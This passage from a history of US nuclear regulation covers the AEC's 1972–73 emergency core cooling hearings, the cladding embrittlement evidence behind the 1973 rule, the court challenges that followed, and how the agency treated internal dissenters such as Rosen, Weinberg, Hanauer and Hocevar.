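The intervenors wanted to question the fifteen members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), who had been examining emergency cooling since 1966. The committee declined to let its members or staff appear. It explained in a letter to the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), that its advice should reach the public only in written reports that represented "a consensus of the Committee".

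A committee that speaks only by consensus can debate freely in private, and no party can quote one member against another. But outsiders cannot tell whether the members agree strongly or have settled on wording they can all accept. When the committee issued its 1956 letter on the Fermi reactor, for example, its members' confidence varied widely.

The commissioners allowed written questions instead. The intervenors submitted 86, and the board approved fifteen outright and three with conditions. In October 1972 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) answered seventeen of them, and its chairman, the engineer Chester Siess, affirmed under oath that the answers were true.

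The questions were much more specific than the committee's letters. Many were about whether the approved calculations were "conservative", meaning that they predicted a worse accident than would really happen. The committee did not believe the calculations always overestimated the temperature of the cladding. It said nobody had measured their margin of safety "in a meaningful way", and it listed thirteen aspects that experiments and analysis had not fully proved to be conservative. These included the treatment of decay heat, the flow of water through the hottest part of the core, the distribution of emergency water, and the brittleness of cladding.

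The committee nevertheless still found "reasonable assurance" that reactors of current design could run without undue risk. These positions are compatible, because a calculation can be too optimistic on one point and still be pessimistic overall. But the committee also agreed that nobody could calculate the uncertainty of the final result without knowing the uncertainty of each input. If the errors are small and independent, the standard formula is

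*s*² = (*a*₁*s*₁)² + (*a*₂*s*₂)² + (*a*₃*s*₃)² + …

Here *s* is the uncertainty in the predicted temperature, each numbered *s* is the uncertainty in one input, and each *a* measures how strongly that input affects the temperature. If the uncertainty in even one important input is unknown, so is the total. The committee's confidence therefore rested on engineering judgement. Its members were well qualified to make that judgement, but outsiders could not check it as they could a proof.

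### Dissent inside the AEC

On 4 February 1972, eight days after the hearing opened, the commissioners ordered the release of internal memoranda that the AEC could have withheld as privileged. Many contained criticism of the regulatory staff's position. By April 1973 the parties had received more than 50,000 pages, including consultants' comments, early drafts of testimony, and over a hundred pages of secretaries' notes from staff discussions. The AEC was far more open than it had been about the 1965 accident study, but it released the papers only after it had issued the criteria and begun licensing reactors under them.

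The staff presented thirteen witnesses to support its position. It also presented five from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor that now ran the safety experiments in Idaho. Some of these twelve disagreed with the staff, at least at first.

Two regulators, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, disagreed with most of the staff's original position, and the staff put their views on the record. Rosen had already told the ACRS that he doubted the computer programs, and in June 1971 he and Colmar had advised the staff's task force that the calculations did not define the performance of emergency cooling well enough to provide a clear basis for licensing. They argued that the AEC could not tell how well the cooling would work, but they did not say that it would fail.

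Philip Rittenhouse, who studied cladding at Oak Ridge, had a narrower objection and more data to support it. His laboratory's experiments suggested that the limit of 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit would not reliably keep cladding from becoming brittle. His colleague William Cottrell had privately warned the AEC of this in December 1971. Under questioning, Rittenhouse also named colleagues who shared his doubts about emergency cooling. His testimony made it harder to present the dispute as one between the AEC's experts and outside opponents of nuclear power.

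Milton Shaw, who controlled the safety research budget, testified that the interim criteria were adequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists later showed the appeals court a memorandum Shaw had written in February 1971, four months before the AEC issued the criteria. In it, Shaw told the AEC's general manager that "no assurance is yet available" that emergency water would reach the core at the intended rate before the cladding and fuel melted.

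The memorandum was awkward for Shaw but did not necessarily contradict his testimony. In it he was discussing a research proposal from General Electric, so he had reason to stress what was unknown, and the AEC had since added requirements meant to allow for the gaps. The commissioners had admitted in June 1971 that no method could realistically predict the whole accident, but they argued that sufficiently pessimistic assumptions could make up for the missing knowledge. Rosen and Colmar doubted that anyone knew enough about the accident to choose those assumptions.

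The manufacturers thought the assumptions were already too pessimistic. The evidence in the record ranged from support for a cladding limit of 2,700 degrees to calls for a virtual halt to reactor licensing. When the staff later proposed stricter limits, all four manufacturers and the utilities agreed that these were conservative, and many witnesses thought they were too conservative.

### Predicting the flow

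The blowdown is the first stage of a loss-of-coolant accident, when the original water escapes. Events in these seconds determine how hot the fuel is when the emergency water arrives. The computer programs divided the reactor into sections and calculated the pressure, flow and temperature in each. They relied on formulas from smaller experiments, many of which had measured heat transfer under steady conditions, although conditions in a blowdown change from second to second. L. J. Ybarrondo, one of the researchers whose views the intervenors cited, said that using steady-state formulas was not necessarily conservative, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed.

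The intervenors found another weak point in how the interim models for pressurised-water reactors estimated flow through the hottest channel. The models calculated the average flow through the core and assumed that this channel received 80 percent of it. The committee called this factor "arbitrary". Newer studies suggested that the true figure could be higher or lower, and a lower figure would mean hotter fuel.

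The manufacturers' best experimental evidence came from the FLECHT (Full Length Emergency Cooling Heat Transfer) tests. Researchers heated a bundle of full-length rods and measured how quickly rising or sprayed water cooled them. The committee thought these data were adequate for the interim models, but did not accept that they demonstrated that the emergency systems worked. The tests for pressurised-water reactors covered only the period when water was refilling the core, and did not measure whether enough water would reach it.

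The AEC dealt with these doubts by changing the calculation. In the final rule, owners of pressurised-water reactors had to calculate the flow through the hottest region, no larger than one bundle of fuel rods, instead of using the 80 percent factor. If the calculation showed that a layer of steam had begun to insulate part of a rod during the blowdown, it could not assume that efficient boiling resumed there before the blowdown ended. Owners also had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102 percent of its permitted power and that radioactive decay produced 20 percent more heat than the proposed industry standard. Together these give

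1.02 × 1.20 = 1.22,

or about 22 percent more decay heat than the standard would predict at full power. These margins made the calculations more pessimistic. They did not test whether the programs had left out something important, as the Idaho experiments had shown an earlier calculation could.

### Water that misses the core

After the semiscale tests, owners of pressurised-water reactors had to assume that all the emergency water injected during the blowdown was lost, but it was difficult to predict when the loss would end. If the escaping steam kept pushing water away for a few seconds longer than the model predicted, the core would start to refill later and from a lower level.

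The commissioners kept the assumption and required each owner to justify, with both analysis and experimental data, when the water began to stay in the reactor. One acceptable choice was the moment when the calculated flow beside the core turned downward and stayed downward.

Steam could also slow the water once it began to rise through the core. A core is 144 inches long, so at one inch per second the water would take

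144 ÷ 1 = 144 seconds,

or nearly two and a half minutes, to cover it. For slower rates the final rule did not let owners take credit for droplets or splashing water. They had to assume that only steam cooled the fuel above the waterline, and allow for any channels that swollen cladding had blocked.

The available evidence could not show whether the critics were right on this point, because the AEC had no test of a complete reactor and LOFT, the experiment designed to provide one, was still years away. The committee did not think that either the distribution of the emergency water or the rate of reflooding had been proven to be conservative, and it supported more research into the best place to inject the water.

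### Swollen and burst fuel

The swelling that Oak Ridge had measured in hot cladding blocks the channels between the rods and thins the metal. If a tube bursts, steam can attack it from the inside as well as the outside.

In the FLECHT tests, researchers had simulated the blockage by putting metal plates among the heated rods. When the intervenors asked whether these tests could settle the question, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards answered "No", because the shape of a real damaged core and the flow of water around obstructions needed more study.

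The Federal Register (1974) notice of the final rule calls the new treatment of swelling the most important change in the calculations. Owners had to predict where the cladding would swell or burst, without underestimating either, and then apply the temperature and oxidation limits there.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. At a constant temperature, the thickness of metal that steam consumes from one side grows roughly with the square root of time:

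*x* = *k*√*t*.

Suppose that a tube's circumference grows by half. Its wall becomes two-thirds as thick, so steam needs to consume only two-thirds as much metal to reach any given percentage. If the tube also bursts and steam attacks both sides, each side needs to lose only one-third as much as the outside of an intact tube. Since time depends on the square of the thickness, the burst tube reaches the limit in

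(1/3)² = 1/9

of the time. An intact tube that could last nine minutes at some temperature would last only one minute after swelling and bursting in this way. A model that ignored swelling could therefore badly overestimate the time available for cooling.

### When cladding turns brittle

The dispute about brittleness produced the clearest evidence and the largest change in the limits. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) reconstructs the dispute from the hearing documents.

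When zirconium alloy reacts with steam, a brittle layer of oxide forms on the surface. The metal just beneath it absorbs so much oxygen that it becomes brittle too. Only the metal further in stays ductile, or able to bend without breaking. When emergency water reaches a hot cladding tube, the tube cools and shrinks suddenly, and it can shatter if too little ductile metal remains.

Rittenhouse and his colleague D. O. Hobson reported experiments on cladding tubes in January 1972. They heated the tubes in steam, plunged them into water and cut them into short rings. They slowly squeezed the rings or crushed them with a sudden blow, at temperatures from 23 to 150 degrees Celsius, and examined the fragments for signs of bending.

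The Oak Ridge researchers suggested that cladding should keep some ductility at about 135 degrees Celsius (275 Fahrenheit), roughly the boiling point of the water refilling the core. In the slow tests, rings met this standard if the two brittle layers together made up no more than 44 percent of the original wall. The staff proposed that figure as a limit in October 1972.

By April 1973 the staff preferred a measure that was easier to calculate, which limited oxidation to 17 percent of the wall's thickness. The two figures describe nearly the same condition. The 17 percent figure counts the metal that would be consumed if all the absorbed oxygen formed oxide, whereas the 44 percent figure also counts metal that has only become brittle. In a typical wall 0.635 millimetres thick, they come to about 0.11 and 0.28 millimetres. The 17 percent limit applied only when oxidation was calculated with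 the Baker-Just equation, a 1962 formula that the AEC required owners to use. According to Hache and Chung, a more accurate formula would have needed a lower limit.

Tests by other laboratories gave similar results. Combustion Engineering, one of the manufacturers, squeezed its own rings, and only those above 17 percent failed. In an earlier series at Argonne, tubes broke during sudden cooling at about 19 and 30 percent, but another survived at 21 percent. The commissioners found "a remarkable uniformity of opinion" on the limit and noted that it fell within "the Rittenhouse criteria".

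But limiting oxidation alone did not prevent brittleness. Hobson had exposed six samples to 2,400 degrees Fahrenheit for only two minutes. More than 65 percent of each sample's wall should still have been ductile, yet all six broke without bending. At that temperature, the inner metal can absorb more than about 0.7 percent oxygen by weight, which makes it brittle too. At 2,200 degrees it cannot absorb that much. The staff therefore recommended lowering the temperature limit from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees, and the commissioners concluded that the data would not support a higher one.

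The strongest evidence on the other side came from tests in which cladding survived being plunged into water. The commissioners found these "reassuring" but refused to base the limit on them, because that would have assumed detailed knowledge of conditions in the core during an accident. In a real reactor, grids and neighbouring rods could hold the cladding in place as it shrank, adding stresses that were absent from the tests. The commissioners preferred to ensure that the cladding could still bend. On this question they accepted the critics' general argument that the AEC did not understand the accident well enough to rely on a precise prediction.

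### The rule of December 1973

The commissioners heard final arguments on 9 October 1973 and issued a 140-page opinion on 28 December. The new rule had five criteria, compared with four in the interim version.

| Subject | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final rule, December 1973 | Reason for the final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (1,204°C) | Hotter metal can dissolve enough oxygen to become brittle throughout |
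| Oxidation at any one point | No separate limit | 17 percent of the wall thickness | Enough ductile metal must remain to keep the tube from shattering |
| Reaction in the whole core | No more than 1 percent of the cladding | No more than 1 percent of the hydrogen that all the cladding around the fuel could produce | The reaction must stay negligible, since it releases heat and explosive gas |
| Shape of the core | Coolable, with the temperature falling before the cladding becomes too brittle | Coolable | Water must still be able to pass between the rods |
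| Long-term cooling | Required | Required | Decay heat continues long after the first minutes |

A core could meet the 1 percent limit, which applied to the core as a whole, even if a few of its hottest rods were badly oxidised. The new 17 percent limit covered those rods because it applied at any single point.

The AEC believed the 100-degree change understated the real margin. It thought the required method probably overstated the heat left in the fuel after the blowdown by several hundred degrees, but admitted that nobody yet had an accepted way to calculate this more accurately.

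The staff had wanted operating plants to submit new calculations within four months of publication. The commissioners gave them six months, starting thirty days after publication, and allowed extensions and exemptions. The AEC's director of regulation had estimated in May 1973 that reactors would have to reduce their power by about 5 percent on average.

### How far the dissent changed the rule

The dissenters had the most influence where they had measurements. Rittenhouse and his colleagues had data that supported particular limits, and the AEC adopted limits based on that data. It also required owners to account for swelling and replaced the flow factor that the ACRS had called arbitrary. In rebuttal testimony in October 1972, after nine months of hearings, the AEC staff abandoned the 2,300-degree limit they had originally defended.

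Some of these changes might have come without a hearing. Under the interim criteria, new experiments could lead to a different temperature limit, and Oak Ridge had started its cladding research before the rulemaking began. The effect of cross-examination is therefore hard to separate from the effect of new results. But the hearing required the staff to compare its rule with those results in public and to explain any remaining disagreement with its consultants, neither of which the AEC had done for the interim criteria.

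Rosen and Colmar had less effect. The new rule required better documentation and more careful calculations, but the AEC still licensed reactors based on computer models that no large test had confirmed. Meeting their objection would have meant either waiting for such a test or building cooling systems that did not need such elaborate predictions.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973) called the staff's proposal acceptable and better than the interim criteria. But the committee wanted a major part of future research to go towards better cooling systems, including designs with enough water and backup equipment that engineers could judge them without "complex evaluation techniques". It also thought that any reactor whose owner had applied for a construction permit after 7 January 1972 should have significantly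 improved emergency cooling, even if an older design met the criteria. The commissioners' five limits did not require this improvement.

### The courts defer to the AEC

During the rulemaking, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the environmental group Friends of the Earth asked a federal court to stop twenty reactors. They accused the AEC of abusing its discretion by relying on the interim criteria, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973). General Electric and some nineteen utilities joined the case to oppose them (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973). The court refused, finding that the plaintiffs were unlikely to win and that a shutdown would cause substantial economic harm. It dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs should have gone to the AEC first.

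They then petitioned the AEC, which also refused. The commissioners wrote that the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety rather than a guarantee, and that none of the experts cited in the petition supported a shutdown. Even Rosen had considered keeping reactors running an acceptable risk in 1971.

In 1974 the appeals court upheld the Pilgrim licence. The Union of Concerned Scientists had relied on Shaw's memorandum and the Oak Ridge letter, neither of which was in the official record of the case. The judges replied that "unanimity among scientists" could rarely be expected, and that disagreement alone did not oblige the AEC to withhold full-power licences.

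In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the D.C. Circuit upheld the AEC's refusal to close the twenty plants. The judges reasoned that if an agency had to shut reactors whenever a witness criticised its current rules, it would be reluctant to hold hearings on better ones. They also noted that Nader and Friends of the Earth had not taken part in the rulemaking.

Both appeals court rulings concerned the interim criteria. The judges asked whether the AEC had acted reasonably and left engineering questions, including whether emergency cooling would work, to the agency. In the Nader case, they counted the ACRS among those who had given the interim criteria "unqualified support", although the committee's written answers to the hearing board had contained many qualifications.

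## 1969-1974: What happened to staff who objected

The AEC listened to some of its internal critics. Its 1973 rule on emergency cooling included limits based on Philip Rittenhouse's measurements, and the hearing record included the objections of Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar. It is harder to establish how the agency treated them as employees, because in the same years it reorganised offices, changed contractors and moved research money, often for reasons unconnected with any individual. Of the best-known objectors to its reactor safety policy, only Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, was clearly dismissed.

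### Two regulators lose influence

On 5 May 1972, during the cooling hearings, the journalist Robert Gillette reported in *Science* that the AEC had reassigned Rosen and Colmar and that both had lost influence. The headline was "At the AEC the Way of the Dissenter Is Hard". Less than a year earlier, the two men had told Stephen Hanauer's task force of their doubts about the cooling calculations.

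The order of events suggests a connection, but the changes may also have been part of an ordinary reorganisation. Manning Muntzing had recently replaced Harold Price as director of regulation and was rearranging the staff. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Deposition of Stephen H. Hanauer* (1979), Hanauer testified that his own title changed after Muntzing took over, although his duties stayed much the same. But managers can also use a reorganisation to move an awkward employee. Gillette's article is good contemporary evidence that the two men lost standing, but weaker evidence of their superiors' motives.

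The AEC did not silence Rosen and Colmar, since the regulatory staff put their views on the hearing record. But if the AEC did move them because of their doubts, the decision hurt the public more than it hurt them, because a regulator who can still testify and draw a salary may no longer be able to hold up a weak application.

### Researchers on contract

Rittenhouse worked for Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge for the AEC. The agency's regulators needed his data, but Milton Shaw's reactor development division, which paid for the laboratories' safety research, had defended the criteria he criticised. Complaints from Oak Ridge and Idaho were mostly about research money and access to the regulators. There is little evidence that anyone punished Rittenhouse personally.

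Gillette examined these complaints in another series in *Science* in September 1972. *Seventies*, an unsigned history of reactor safety research, summarises the main charges. Shaw's division had allegedly diverted money from water-reactor safety to the breeder, shown little interest in the regulators' requests for technical help, and forbidden safety researchers to contact the regulatory staff directly.

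The last charge was serious because the regulators learned of many research results through informal conversations. If Shaw's managers stopped those conversations, they could keep a troubling result from the people who issued licences without altering any reports. But any ban was incomplete, since regulators and division officials had discussed the failed Idaho tests with the ACRS in May 1971, and twelve contractor employees testified at the cooling hearings.

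The regulators also depended on Shaw for analysis. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Containment Response Analytical Model Development* (1971), the regulatory staff told him they had an "immediate need" for better ways to calculate pressure and temperature inside a containment. They could check only the peak pressure themselves, and only in two types of building, which did not include a newer Westinghouse design that used ice to condense steam.

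Layoffs in Idaho are easier to document than retaliation. Nuclear Green, a blog by the son of an Oak Ridge chemist, quotes the Idaho laboratory's official history on LOFT, a reactor meant to test a loss-of-coolant accident. After Shaw stopped construction to impose stricter quality standards, the laboratory laid people off, work kept starting and stopping, and officials withheld money Congress had appropriated. Most of these events came before the 1970 semiscale tests, so they cannot have been punishment for the results.

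The threat to the LOFT researchers' jobs in 1971 came closer in time to the bad news. But one of Shaw's managers had warned the regulators about it, and Seaborg then sought emergency funds. The science writer Robert Pool, whom the blog also quotes, writes that in 1972 Shaw split a $53 million safety budget equally between water reactors and the breeder. That would have given water reactors about $26.5 million, slightly more than in the preceding years. These figures fit Shaw's known preference for the breeder better than an attempt to punish the Idaho researchers.

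Even without such an attempt, the AEC's funding of research gave scientists a reason to be careful. A researcher's salary usually came from a project, the project depended on Shaw's division, and the company running the laboratory depended on the AEC for its contract. If the division ended a project, the contractor had to find its staff other work or let them go. The AEC did not need to dismiss anyone or explain its decision to those who lost their jobs. A laboratory manager who foresaw this could ask a scientist to soften a report, and there might be no written order to do so.

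Contractors knew that the AEC could replace them. It had already changed the company in charge of its Idaho research more than once. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* attributes one of these changes to the agency's desire for better engineering, documentation and reliability. Those demands were legitimate, but they did not make the next contractor feel more secure.

In Nuclear Green's *Milton Shaw Part II* (2008), Chuck Rice, a former president of Aerojet Nuclear, recalls a dinner at which Shaw berated the company's managers for everything they had done wrong. Rice then praised their work. As he left, a colleague thanked him and added, "You'll be fired, but it was nice to hear it." The colleague may have been joking, and Rice had not raised a safety objection. The story is evidence of Shaw's reputation among contractors, but it does not show that anyone was punished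 for dissent.

Other recollections are less reliable. The blogger writes that his father left Oak Ridge's safety research group in 1964 after seeing early signs of pressure from Shaw, but Shaw did not take charge of the division until 1965.

The same contract system figured in a dispute about radiation and health. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, of the AEC's Livermore laboratory in California, argued that the federal limit on public exposure was far too high. They estimated that if everyone in the country received the permitted average dose, about 17,000 more people would develop cancer each year. The AEC replied that nuclear plants exposed the public to only a small fraction of that dose. Tamplin later lost most of his research staff, and both men accused the AEC and the laboratory of reprisals, which officials denied. By December 1974 Tamplin was representing an environmental group,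 the Natural Resources Defense Council, at a government hearing on plutonium. *NRDC Statement at the Environmental Protection Agency Public Hearings* (Speth, Tamplin and Cochran, 1974) opposed the use of plutonium as a commercial fuel.

Gofman and Tamplin disputed how much harm a given dose of radiation causes, while Rosen and Rittenhouse asked whether a cooling system would work. Gofman and Tamplin's case therefore does not help in judging the reactor engineers' claims, but in both cases it is hard to prove why managers acted as they did. A critic whose staff is cut may cite the timing as evidence of retaliation, but managers can attribute the cut to the budget.

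### The removal of Alvin Weinberg

Weinberg was hard to portray as an enemy of nuclear power. He had worked on the wartime reactors that made plutonium, helped develop the pressurised-water reactor for submarines, and directed Oak Ridge since 1955. He wanted many more reactors, so he worried about accidents that other officials considered too rare to matter.

In a magazine essay published in 1979, Weinberg explained this reasoning with some simple arithmetic. Suppose that each reactor has a one in 20,000 chance per year of an accident that releases a significant amount of radioactivity. With 100 reactors, the expected number of accidents is

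100 × 1/20,000 = 1/200 per year,

or one every two centuries. With 10,000 reactors around the world, it is

10,000 × 1/20,000 = 1/2 per year,

or one every two years. Weinberg did not think the public would accept nuclear power on those terms, even if few people were hurt. A safety record that was good enough for a small industry could therefore ruin a large one.

Alvin Weinberg's concerns had put him at odds with the AEC by the early 1970s, according to *Alvin M. Weinberg* (Wadsworth, 2008), a tribute by a later director of his laboratory. In 1972 Union Carbide's management told Weinberg it was firing him. He took a year's leave of absence and formally resigned in December 1973 after eighteen years as director, so the official dates alone do not show that he was forced out.

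Wadsworth does not record any reason that Union Carbide gave, or any order from the AEC. The most direct evidence of a connection with safety is in Weinberg's memoir, *The First Nuclear Era* (1994), where he recalled Representative Chet Holifield telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. Holifield was one of the most powerful members of the Joint Committee, which authorised the AEC's budget, and the AEC paid Union Carbide. But Weinberg published this account more than twenty years later, and the remark does not prove that Holifield or Shaw told Union Carbide to act.

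Weinberg had other disagreements with the same people. Oak Ridge was developing a breeder reactor fueled by molten salt, while Shaw was committed to the sodium-cooled breeder. Weinberg also wanted the national laboratories to study environmental problems, and Holifield opposed a proposal for a national environmental laboratory. In the memoir, Weinberg presented the break as a wider conflict over his attitudes and his view of the future. Nuclear Green claims that Shaw got rid of him but cites no supporting document. The dismissal is well established, and safety was probably one cause, but there is no good reason to call it the only one.

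Weinberg continued to work on federal energy policy after his dismissal. In January 1974, the month after his formal resignation, he went to Washington to direct a federal office of energy research and development. The Department of Energy gave him its Enrico Fermi Award in 1980, and he later said that leaving Oak Ridge was one of the best things that ever happened to him. His later success does not show that the dismissal was fair. Other laboratory employees had much less standing and could reasonably conclude that their own jobs were not safe either.

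### "An idea to kick around"

On 20 September 1972 Stephen Hanauer, technical adviser to the director of regulation, sent three senior regulators what he called "an idea to kick around". He proposed that the AEC stop accepting a type of containment used by both General Electric and Westinghouse.

A conventional, or "dry", containment is large and strong enough to hold all the steam that escapes when a main pipe breaks. A pressure-suppression containment is smaller and weaker because it condenses the steam as it escapes. In General Electric's designs, the steam leaves the space around the reactor and bubbles through a pool of water, while in Westinghouse's design it flows over ice. Condensed steam takes up very little room, so the pressure stays low. But if steam arrives faster than the water or ice can condense it, or if some of it bypasses them, the pressure can exceed what the building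 was designed to withstand.

In *Pressure-Suppression Containments* (1972), Hanauer thought that the disadvantages of these containments outweighed the advantages. He wrote that General Electric had tested its system about ten years earlier, and the AEC had accepted the company's interpretation of the results. The regulators had recently reexamined the data and now believed this interpretation was wrong because it relied on tests that did not represent accident conditions. They had ordered an independent study of the ice design to reduce the chance of a similar mistake.

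His next concern was steam that bypassed the water or ice. Ten months earlier, in *Bypass Effects in GE Pressure Suppression Containments*, Hanauer (1971) had sent colleagues a draft review of the problem and warned that a "poorly attended" meeting had not fully discussed one of its decisions. In the 1972 memorandum he pointed out that the AEC's approved programmes tested neither the strength nor the leakage of the barrier between the two parts of the containment.

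Most of the designs also needed valves in that barrier to keep it from collapsing if the pressure on one side fell too low. A valve stuck open would let steam bypass the water. At Quad Cities 2, a General Electric plant in Illinois, inspectors had recently found five of these valves partly open. The AEC had already been worried about them, and the owner had added a second set of indicators to show whether they were closed, but the indicators failed to show the problem.

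Hydrogen was another danger. Overheated cladding produces the same amount of hydrogen in any building, but it is more concentrated in a small one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an accident adds two volumes of hydrogen to a dry containment that holds 100 volumes of air. Hydrogen then makes up

2 ÷ (100 + 2) ≈ 2 percent

of the mixture, which is below the roughly 4 percent at which it can start to burn. In a containment one-sixth the size, the same hydrogen makes up

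2 ÷ (16.7 + 2) ≈ 11 percent.

Owners of General Electric's smaller containments had to fill them with inert gas for this reason. The larger pressure-suppression designs needed powerful fans to mix the air, and the fans required more large valves. If a valve opened at the wrong time, steam could bypass the ice or water, and if it failed to open when needed, hydrogen could build up. Hanauer called the lack of backup valves a serious omission.

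He also listed some points in the designs' favour. He thought the water would probably remove some radioactive iodine from the steam, though he found General Electric's claim that it removed all but one part in 30,000 "hard to swallow" and wondered why the company had not measured the removal. He judged the margins for the rate and distribution of steam probably adequate. He was not convinced that the smaller buildings saved much money once the AEC counted all the extra equipment, and he wanted better cost figures.

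Hanauer proposed that the AEC discourage new pressure-suppression designs and refuse them in construction permit applications filed after a certain date, perhaps two years after it adopted the policy. He did not suggest closing any plant or rejecting any application already under review.

### Hendrie's reply

Five days later Joseph Hendrie, another senior regulator, sent his opinion to John O'Leary, the head of licensing. Hendrie (1972) called the idea "an attractive one in some ways" and agreed that dry containments had the advantage of "brute simplicity". Steam bypassing the water could not be a problem in them, because they did not rely on water.

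But he opposed the change. He wrote that everyone in the nuclear field, including the regulatory staff and the ACRS, had accepted pressure suppression. Reversing this "hallowed policy", especially at that time, "could well be the end of nuclear power", he wrote. He said it would call into question the plants already running, might prevent the AEC from licensing General Electric and Westinghouse plants then under review, and would create more turmoil than he could "stand thinking about". The AEC did not adopt Hanauer's proposal.

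Hendrie had reason to worry that if the AEC announced that a containment was not good enough for future reactors, opponents would ask why it was good enough for existing ones. The agency was already defending its cooling rules in a national hearing. But regulators often set stricter standards for new plants than for old ones. In 1973, for example, the ACRS recommended better emergency cooling for newer reactors without calling for the older ones to close. Hanauer's two-year delay would also have given manufacturers time to redesign their plants.

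Hendrie's two-paragraph note did not answer Hanauer's points about the valves, the tests or the hydrogen. Hendrie may have believed that the regulators could solve each of these problems without abandoning the design. But the reasons he wrote down for rejecting the idea concerned its effect on licences and the industry, so the note is unusually clear evidence that promotional goals could influence a safety decision. It is not evidence that he believed the plants were dangerous and concealed it.

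The two memoranda caused little trouble until members of Congress began asking about them in 1978. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical update on pressure suppression type containments* answered Hanauer's technical questions. Senator Robert Stafford questioned Hendrie and Hanauer further at a hearing in February 1980, and Hendrie answered by letter in April. Later that year Hendrie wrote to Senator Gary Hart to defend other notes from his time as an AEC regulator. He said they were internal messages to people who knew the background, and were often cryptic, sometimes bad-tempered and sometimes attempts at humour. He accused the Union of Concerned Scientists of interpreting them in the worst possible way. Any short office note can be misread, but Hendrie's meaning in the 1972 reply is fairly plain.

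The designs remained in use for decades. Newspapers rediscovered the memoranda after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the Union of Concerned Scientists counted 35 American boiling-water reactors with pressure-suppression containments and nine pressurised-water reactors that used ice.

### Objectors who kept their posts

Hanauer did not suffer any visible penalty. He chaired the ACRS in 1969 and joined the AEC full-time in 1970. In his 1979 deposition he said he had served as the senior technical adviser for about nine years, first at the AEC and then at its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). During that time his office gained a small technical staff and then a statistics branch. By 1979 he was directing the NRC's work on unresolved safety problems and supervising twenty task groups. Hendrie rose higher, becoming chairman of the NRC in August 1977, according to the President's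 Commission on Three Mile Island's *Interview of Joseph Mallam Hendrie* (1979).

Others who had raised awkward questions also advanced in their careers. Nunzio Palladino, who had helped draft the 1966 warning about melted cores that the commissioners asked the ACRS not to send, became chairman of the NRC in 1981. Shaw, by contrast, lost control of water-reactor safety research in 1973, when the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, gave it to a separate division and sought much more money for it.

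These careers are hard to reconcile with a general policy of punishing anyone who raised a safety concern. But Hanauer and Palladino had expressed their concerns in private and accepted the decision when they lost, whereas Rosen and Colmar's disagreement became part of a public hearing. This may explain why some objectors did better than others, but seniority and the staff reorganisation could also account for much of the difference, and there are too few cases to be sure. Objecting in private was safer for the objector, but it also made the objection easier for the AEC to reject, since nobody outside the agency knew to ask for an explanation.

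### Carl Hocevar resigns

Carl Hocevar made his objection public by resigning. He had spent seven years in Idaho at Aerojet Nuclear and its predecessors, developing computer programs to predict what happens in a loss-of-coolant accident. He was the main author of THETA 1-B, which calculated fuel rod temperatures and which the AEC had accepted for safety analysis.

On 21 September 1974 Hocevar wrote to Ray that he was resigning so that he could be "free to tell the American people the truth" about nuclear plants. In Hocevar's *AEC Letter* (1974) he said that he could not express his concerns freely as an Aerojet employee and would now work for the Union of Concerned Scientists. His letter is direct evidence that a contractor's employee felt unable to speak freely, but it does not identify anyone who stopped him or mention a threat, a reprimand or a loss of pay.

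Hocevar's technical complaint was close to Rosen's. He argued that the programs could not describe a real accident with reasonable reliability, and that the AEC was using "shaky and unproven" predictions to answer vital safety questions. He wanted experiments to check the predictions. He also accused the AEC of adopting his laboratory's methods in 1971 while completely ignoring its reports on their limitations. That charge was too strong, since both the interim criteria and the final rule had allowed for some of those limitations, but Hocevar knew the weaknesses of one of the programs better than almost anyone.

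Hocevar told Ray that many people had resigned because the AEC refused to take its experts' advice, and that several of his colleagues had gone to work helping utilities understand the safety problems. He thought the public deserved the same information as the companies. He urged the country to consider halting all nuclear plant construction while engineers tried to answer the remaining questions. According to *Seventies*, his letter appeared on the front page of the *New York Times*.

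## 1973-1975: The files are released and Congress splits the agency

In 1973, before Carl Hocevar resigned, the AEC released its files on the WASH-740 update, an unwelcome safety study it had decided not to publish eight years earlier. The release let the public see how the agency had treated the study. Critics of nuclear power had threatened to sue for the papers under the Freedom of Information Act, a 1966 law that lets people request federal records and take an agency to court if it refuses.

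The files contained numbered drafts, minutes and letters, but no final report, because Brookhaven had never issued one. In June 1980 the journalist Karl Grossman asked the AEC's successor for a page from Document 136. This document was a letter of 13 April 1965 from D. N. Sunderman of the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, to Stanley Szawlewicz, the AEC research official who had warned that the coal lobby would quote the worst case.

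Since 1965 the AEC had described the update as a study it had never completed. The released files showed what that description left out, including Clifford Beck's plan to give Congress a summary without damage figures. Critics got the frightening estimate in 1973 along with officials' discussions of how to avoid publishing it, rather than in 1965 with the agency's explanation beside it. Walker writes that by withholding the study the AEC risked having to explain it later "under much more awkward circumstances", as it did in 1973.

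The AEC was still slow to share bad news. On 21 October 1973 an accident shut down the San Onofre plant in California. The owner told the AEC that day, but the public learned of it a month later from the *Los Angeles Times*. When the newspaper's reporter asked about the secrecy, an AEC official had no explanation.

The ACRS was more forthcoming. In *Release of ACRS Documents*, its chairman, Stratton (1974), told the AEC that the committee would make public the minutes of all its meetings since 1957, its consultants' reports, and any drafts it had discussed with outsiders. Until then it had released a limited number of papers in response to court orders and information requests. It would delete names from the minutes of its private sessions so that members could still speak freely. In 1956, deleting names would have met much of the AEC's objection that advisers would be less frank if their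 advice became public.

### A new home for safety research

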